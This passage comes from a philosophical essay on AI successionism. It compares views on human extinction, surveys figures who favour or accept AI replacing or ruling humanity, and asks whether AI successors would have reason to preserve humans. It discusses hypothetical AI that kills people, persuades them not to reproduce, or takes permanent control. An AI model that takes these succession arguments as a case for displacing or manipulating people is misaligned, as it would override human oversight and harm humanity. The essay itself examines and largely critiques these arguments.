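Suppose a superintelligent AI ends humanity, either by killing everyone or by persuading everyone not to have children. Torres distinguishes the process of dying out from the state that follows, and sorts views about such cases into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only if the process is bad. On *further-loss views*, the absence of humanity afterwards is bad too. On *pro-extinctionist views*, this absence would be better than humanity's continued existence, though most pro-extinctionists reject violence as a means.

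| View | AI persuades everyone not to have children | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if the persuasion is honest | Very bad, because of the suffering and the lives cut short |
| Further-loss | Bad, because of what the world loses | Bad for both reasons |
| Pro-extinctionist | An improvement | Very bad while it happens, and an improvement afterwards |

Torres leans towards equivalence but thinks that humanity dying out in a catastrophe would be far worse than the death toll suggests. In most disasters, people can tell themselves that it isn't the end of the world. Knowing that it is could cause despair that no ordinary disaster causes.

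On an equivalence view, humanity has no final value of the kind Frick describes, or at least losing that value would not be bad. This removes one objection to AI succession but doesn't support it. If the absence of humans harms nobody once they are gone, the absence of happy machines harms nobody either. Successors have something to make up for only if a further-loss view is correct.

Pro-extinctionists need not favour AI succession. Someone who wants to end suffering has reason to fear conscious machines, which might suffer too, and would prefer an empty planet. Someone who wants humanity to make room for other species would first want to know how much land and water the machines would use.

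Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, uses "pro-extinctionism" more broadly and argues that the newer term, "AI successionism", obscures how common pro-extinctionism is in Silicon Valley. Successionists want to build separate AIs that displace us. Many others reject that but hope to merge with machines or upload their minds, as in scenario (b), which Torres thinks would also eliminate the biological species. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which ordinary humans live alongside their successors, from a "replacement view", on which they do not, and considers coexistence totally implausible because humans would be useless to far more advanced beings and would use up resources that those beings wanted.

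This is reasonable as a warning about incentives. But Torres's examples include people who have never said that they want *Homo sapiens* to disappear, and people don't necessarily want an outcome just because they should have foreseen it. Humans also wouldn't necessarily disappear if they became useless. Some people would go to a lot of trouble to save the tidal shore beggar's-tick, a plant that is useless to nearly everyone.

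### The public debate

The word "successionist" reached a wide audience in May 2026 with Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, in which Sigal Samuel called for a new humanism to oppose AI succession. By Samuel's definition, which Torres quotes, successionists regard AI as "our rightful heir". They think AI could become morally better than people, so it would be wrong to hold it back or even align it with human values.

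Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has done the most to popularise the phrase "worthy successor". Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* quotes his definition, under which a worthy successor would have more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value than all of humanity. He calls creating one the great and ultimately the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence. Shapiro (2026), a critic who once held similar views, says in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella thinks people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

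Faggella's argument is that a successor's greater moral value could compensate for the loss of humanity. It assumes that the moral value of people and machines can be compared, that a machine could have more, and that whoever has more should take over. The last assumption is the weakest. A wiser, kinder and happier family doesn't acquire a right to its neighbors' house. Faggella could reply that the whole future is at stake, not just a house, but he would then need to explain why the better beings must have all of it. His definition of a worthy successor also leaves open how to tell whether a particular machine qualifies before giving it control, which is the harder problem.

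Tech Policy Press also quotes Google co-founder Larry Page describing digital life as "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. This view seems to place value in the process of evolution, so that it passes to whatever comes next, much as Rolston thinks natural turnover preserves what matters about species. But a step can be natural without being desirable for those it replaces, as when an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs and mammals took their place.

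In October 2026, Elon Musk called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", in a post reproduced in Torres (2026), *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Musk doesn't quite call for replacing humanity in the post, though many readers took it that way. But his metaphor gives people only instrumental value, since nobody keeps a bootloader running for its own sake.

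The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues instead that succession is inevitable. His premises are that no single authority governs humanity, that researchers will eventually understand how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see the machines as offspring to be proud of or as something to dread. But his premises are forecasts, so they don't show that succession would be good, and people can prepare for something bad without being proud of it. Humanity could also lose power without dying out, just as blackbirds are still plentiful even though people have far more power than they do. If machines count as offspring, some of humanity's value might transfer to them through kinship, but the forecasts don't establish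 that.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that people's lives are more meaningful if human-like lives continue after them in a "collective afterlife", and that artificial beings could provide one. His argument develops Scheffler's in *Death and the Afterlife* and depends less on what the machines would be worth. But it supports having artificial offspring in addition to human ones just as well as it supports having them instead.

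Not all successionists want to maximise something. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* agrees that it would be absurd to fill the universe with whatever scored highest on some formula, but imagines people coming to admire a compassionate and poetic AI enough to prefer it. The commenter adds that any forest on Earth could be better in some way, though Cohen could accept this and still refuse to cut the forest down.

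Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, opposes succession on the grounds that people may favour their own kind and that AI isn't their kind. She could therefore grant that everything valuable about humanity would transfer to the machines and still not want them to take our place. Like Bernard Williams's appeal to loyalty, her argument gives an impartial outsider no reason to take our side, but successionists are asking humans to step aside, and humans aren't outsiders.

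Shiller and Singer would both call it a bias to prefer humanity's survival to its replacement by AI. But "speciesist" better describes someone who ignores a machine's pain than someone who merely declines to be replaced, as most parents would decline to exchange their son for a cleverer boy.

Each side also explains why the other believes what it does. Shiller thinks that attachment to our own existence makes people resist his conclusion. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* proposes that AI developers are under strain and are drawn to stories in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future will be good. Both explanations may be true, but neither shows that a view is mistaken, because a comforting belief can still be right.

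It is hard to say how many people in the industry are successionists. David A. Price called them "cheerful apocalyptics" in a *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Landymore reports on in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. A larger group seems willing to accept *handover*, in which AI takes permanent control while people live on. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who said that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying.

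Connor Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that one writer, Teslo, estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November 2026, but Williams thinks Amodei's writings and the statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest support for it.

The public appears unconvinced by any of this. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) discusses a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans and concludes that they don't find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. An unpopular view can be correct, but Shiller rules out replacing people against their wishes, so his proposal can't go ahead on his own terms if most people keep wanting a human future.

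### Whether AI would have reason to keep humans

Handing control to AI would leave humans in something like the position of a protected species, because their survival would depend on the value that more powerful beings placed on them. The argument in environmental ethics for preserving other species could then apply to humans. If species have final value, and this gives any being that can respond to reasons some reason to preserve them, then AI successors that could respond to reasons would have some reason to preserve humans.

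The features of humanity that would not transfer to AI give it the clearest reason to keep us. In Rolston's example, a developer who bulldozes the last hundred rhododendrons ends a line that nobody can restart. An AI that let the last humans die would do the same. An AI that cared about history might also value people as the origin of its own culture, as a scholar values the last fluent speakers of an ancient language even when good recordings exist. Bradley's appeal to variety would also support keeping us. Human capacities give a weaker reason. If AI could already reason and compose music, human reasoning and music would add less, although Cohen would still want to keep the particular beings who had those capacities first.

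Uncertainty about consciousness gives the machines another reason to preserve humanity. If they couldn't establish whether they had experiences, humans and other animals would be the surest examples of conscious life they had. Letting people die out would risk ending all appreciation of music, or all understanding of why pain is bad, and the machines would never find out. Persson's point about option value also applies, since humans might notice an error that every machine had inherited from the same training.

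People's treatment of other species suggests that such reasons might have a limited effect. The year after the Supreme Court blocked a dam to protect the snail darter, Congress exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act. People have long recognised the value of species, but they have let many disappear when saving them was expensive, and they tend to save the ones they find attractive.

Humans would be better off if powerful AI respected them as individuals than if it conserved them as a species. Even successful conservation is an unattractive model, because wardens move animals around, choose which of them breed and shoot some of them for the good of the population. An AI could preserve *Homo sapiens* in this way by keeping a few thousand people, roughly Shiller's token number, on a reserve. That would protect the lineage but do very little for humanity's flourishing. People have individual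 claims against being killed, penned in or bred, and those claims don't depend on how many other humans there are.

The AI in scenario (d) might also understand this argument perfectly well and not care, in which case the argument would have no effect on it. But the argument does weaken Faggella's position. If humans have final value and keeping them would take few resources, a successor with better moral judgement than ours should see the point of keeping them. An AI that was willing to replace humanity would to that extent look less worthy of replacing it. Faggella could answer, as Shiller does, that a wiser being might find a better use for the resources. That answer is less convincing because people don't need a large share of the universe.

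### Irreversibility and coexistence

If humanity continues, people can still hand over to AI successors later, but if they die out, they can't come back to correct a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that a human future is worth 100, a future of conscious machines 120 and a future of unconscious machines 0, and that there is a 90 per cent chance the machines would be conscious.

| Policy | Expected value |
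|---|---|
| Never hand over | 100 |
| Hand over now | 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 0 = 108 |
| Find out first, and hand over only if the machines are conscious | 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 100 = 118 |

Even on figures that favour succession, people should wait if the delay loses less than 10 in value. Waiting is worth less if nobody is likely to find out whether the machines have experiences, and the problem of zombies suggests that behaviour alone may never show this. Coexistence doesn't depend on an answer, because there would still be people if the machines had no experiences, and the world would have both if they did. It also means that someone who is unsure whether humanity's final value lies in its lineage or its capacities doesn't have to decide.

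A successionist can object that delay harms the happy machines that would have lived in the meantime. Someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality won't find this persuasive, and someone who accepts the total view should compare the loss with a future that might last for billions of years. A century's delay would then be a small loss if it prevented a mistake affecting that entire future.

The objection that coexistence wouldn't last is more serious. Once machines are much more powerful than people, the machines decide whether to keep sharing the world. People can't reverse that loss of control any more than they can reverse extinction, so irreversibility is a reason to avoid both. Anyone who recommends coexistence as the cautious option has to explain what would make the machines maintain it. Good intentions at the handover are not enough, because the machines' goals may change as they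 keep learning.

In the emergency that Lavazza and Vilaça describe, a virus is certain to kill everyone, so humans and AI successors could not coexist. Caution would then favor building successors, because failing to build them in time would be the irreversible mistake.

Machines might one day make human extinction less final by growing new humans from stored genomes. This could bring back human capacities but not, on Hull's view, the human lineage. Like Frick's disconnected generations, the new people would have no older generation to learn from, and they would know about their ancestors only what the machines told them.
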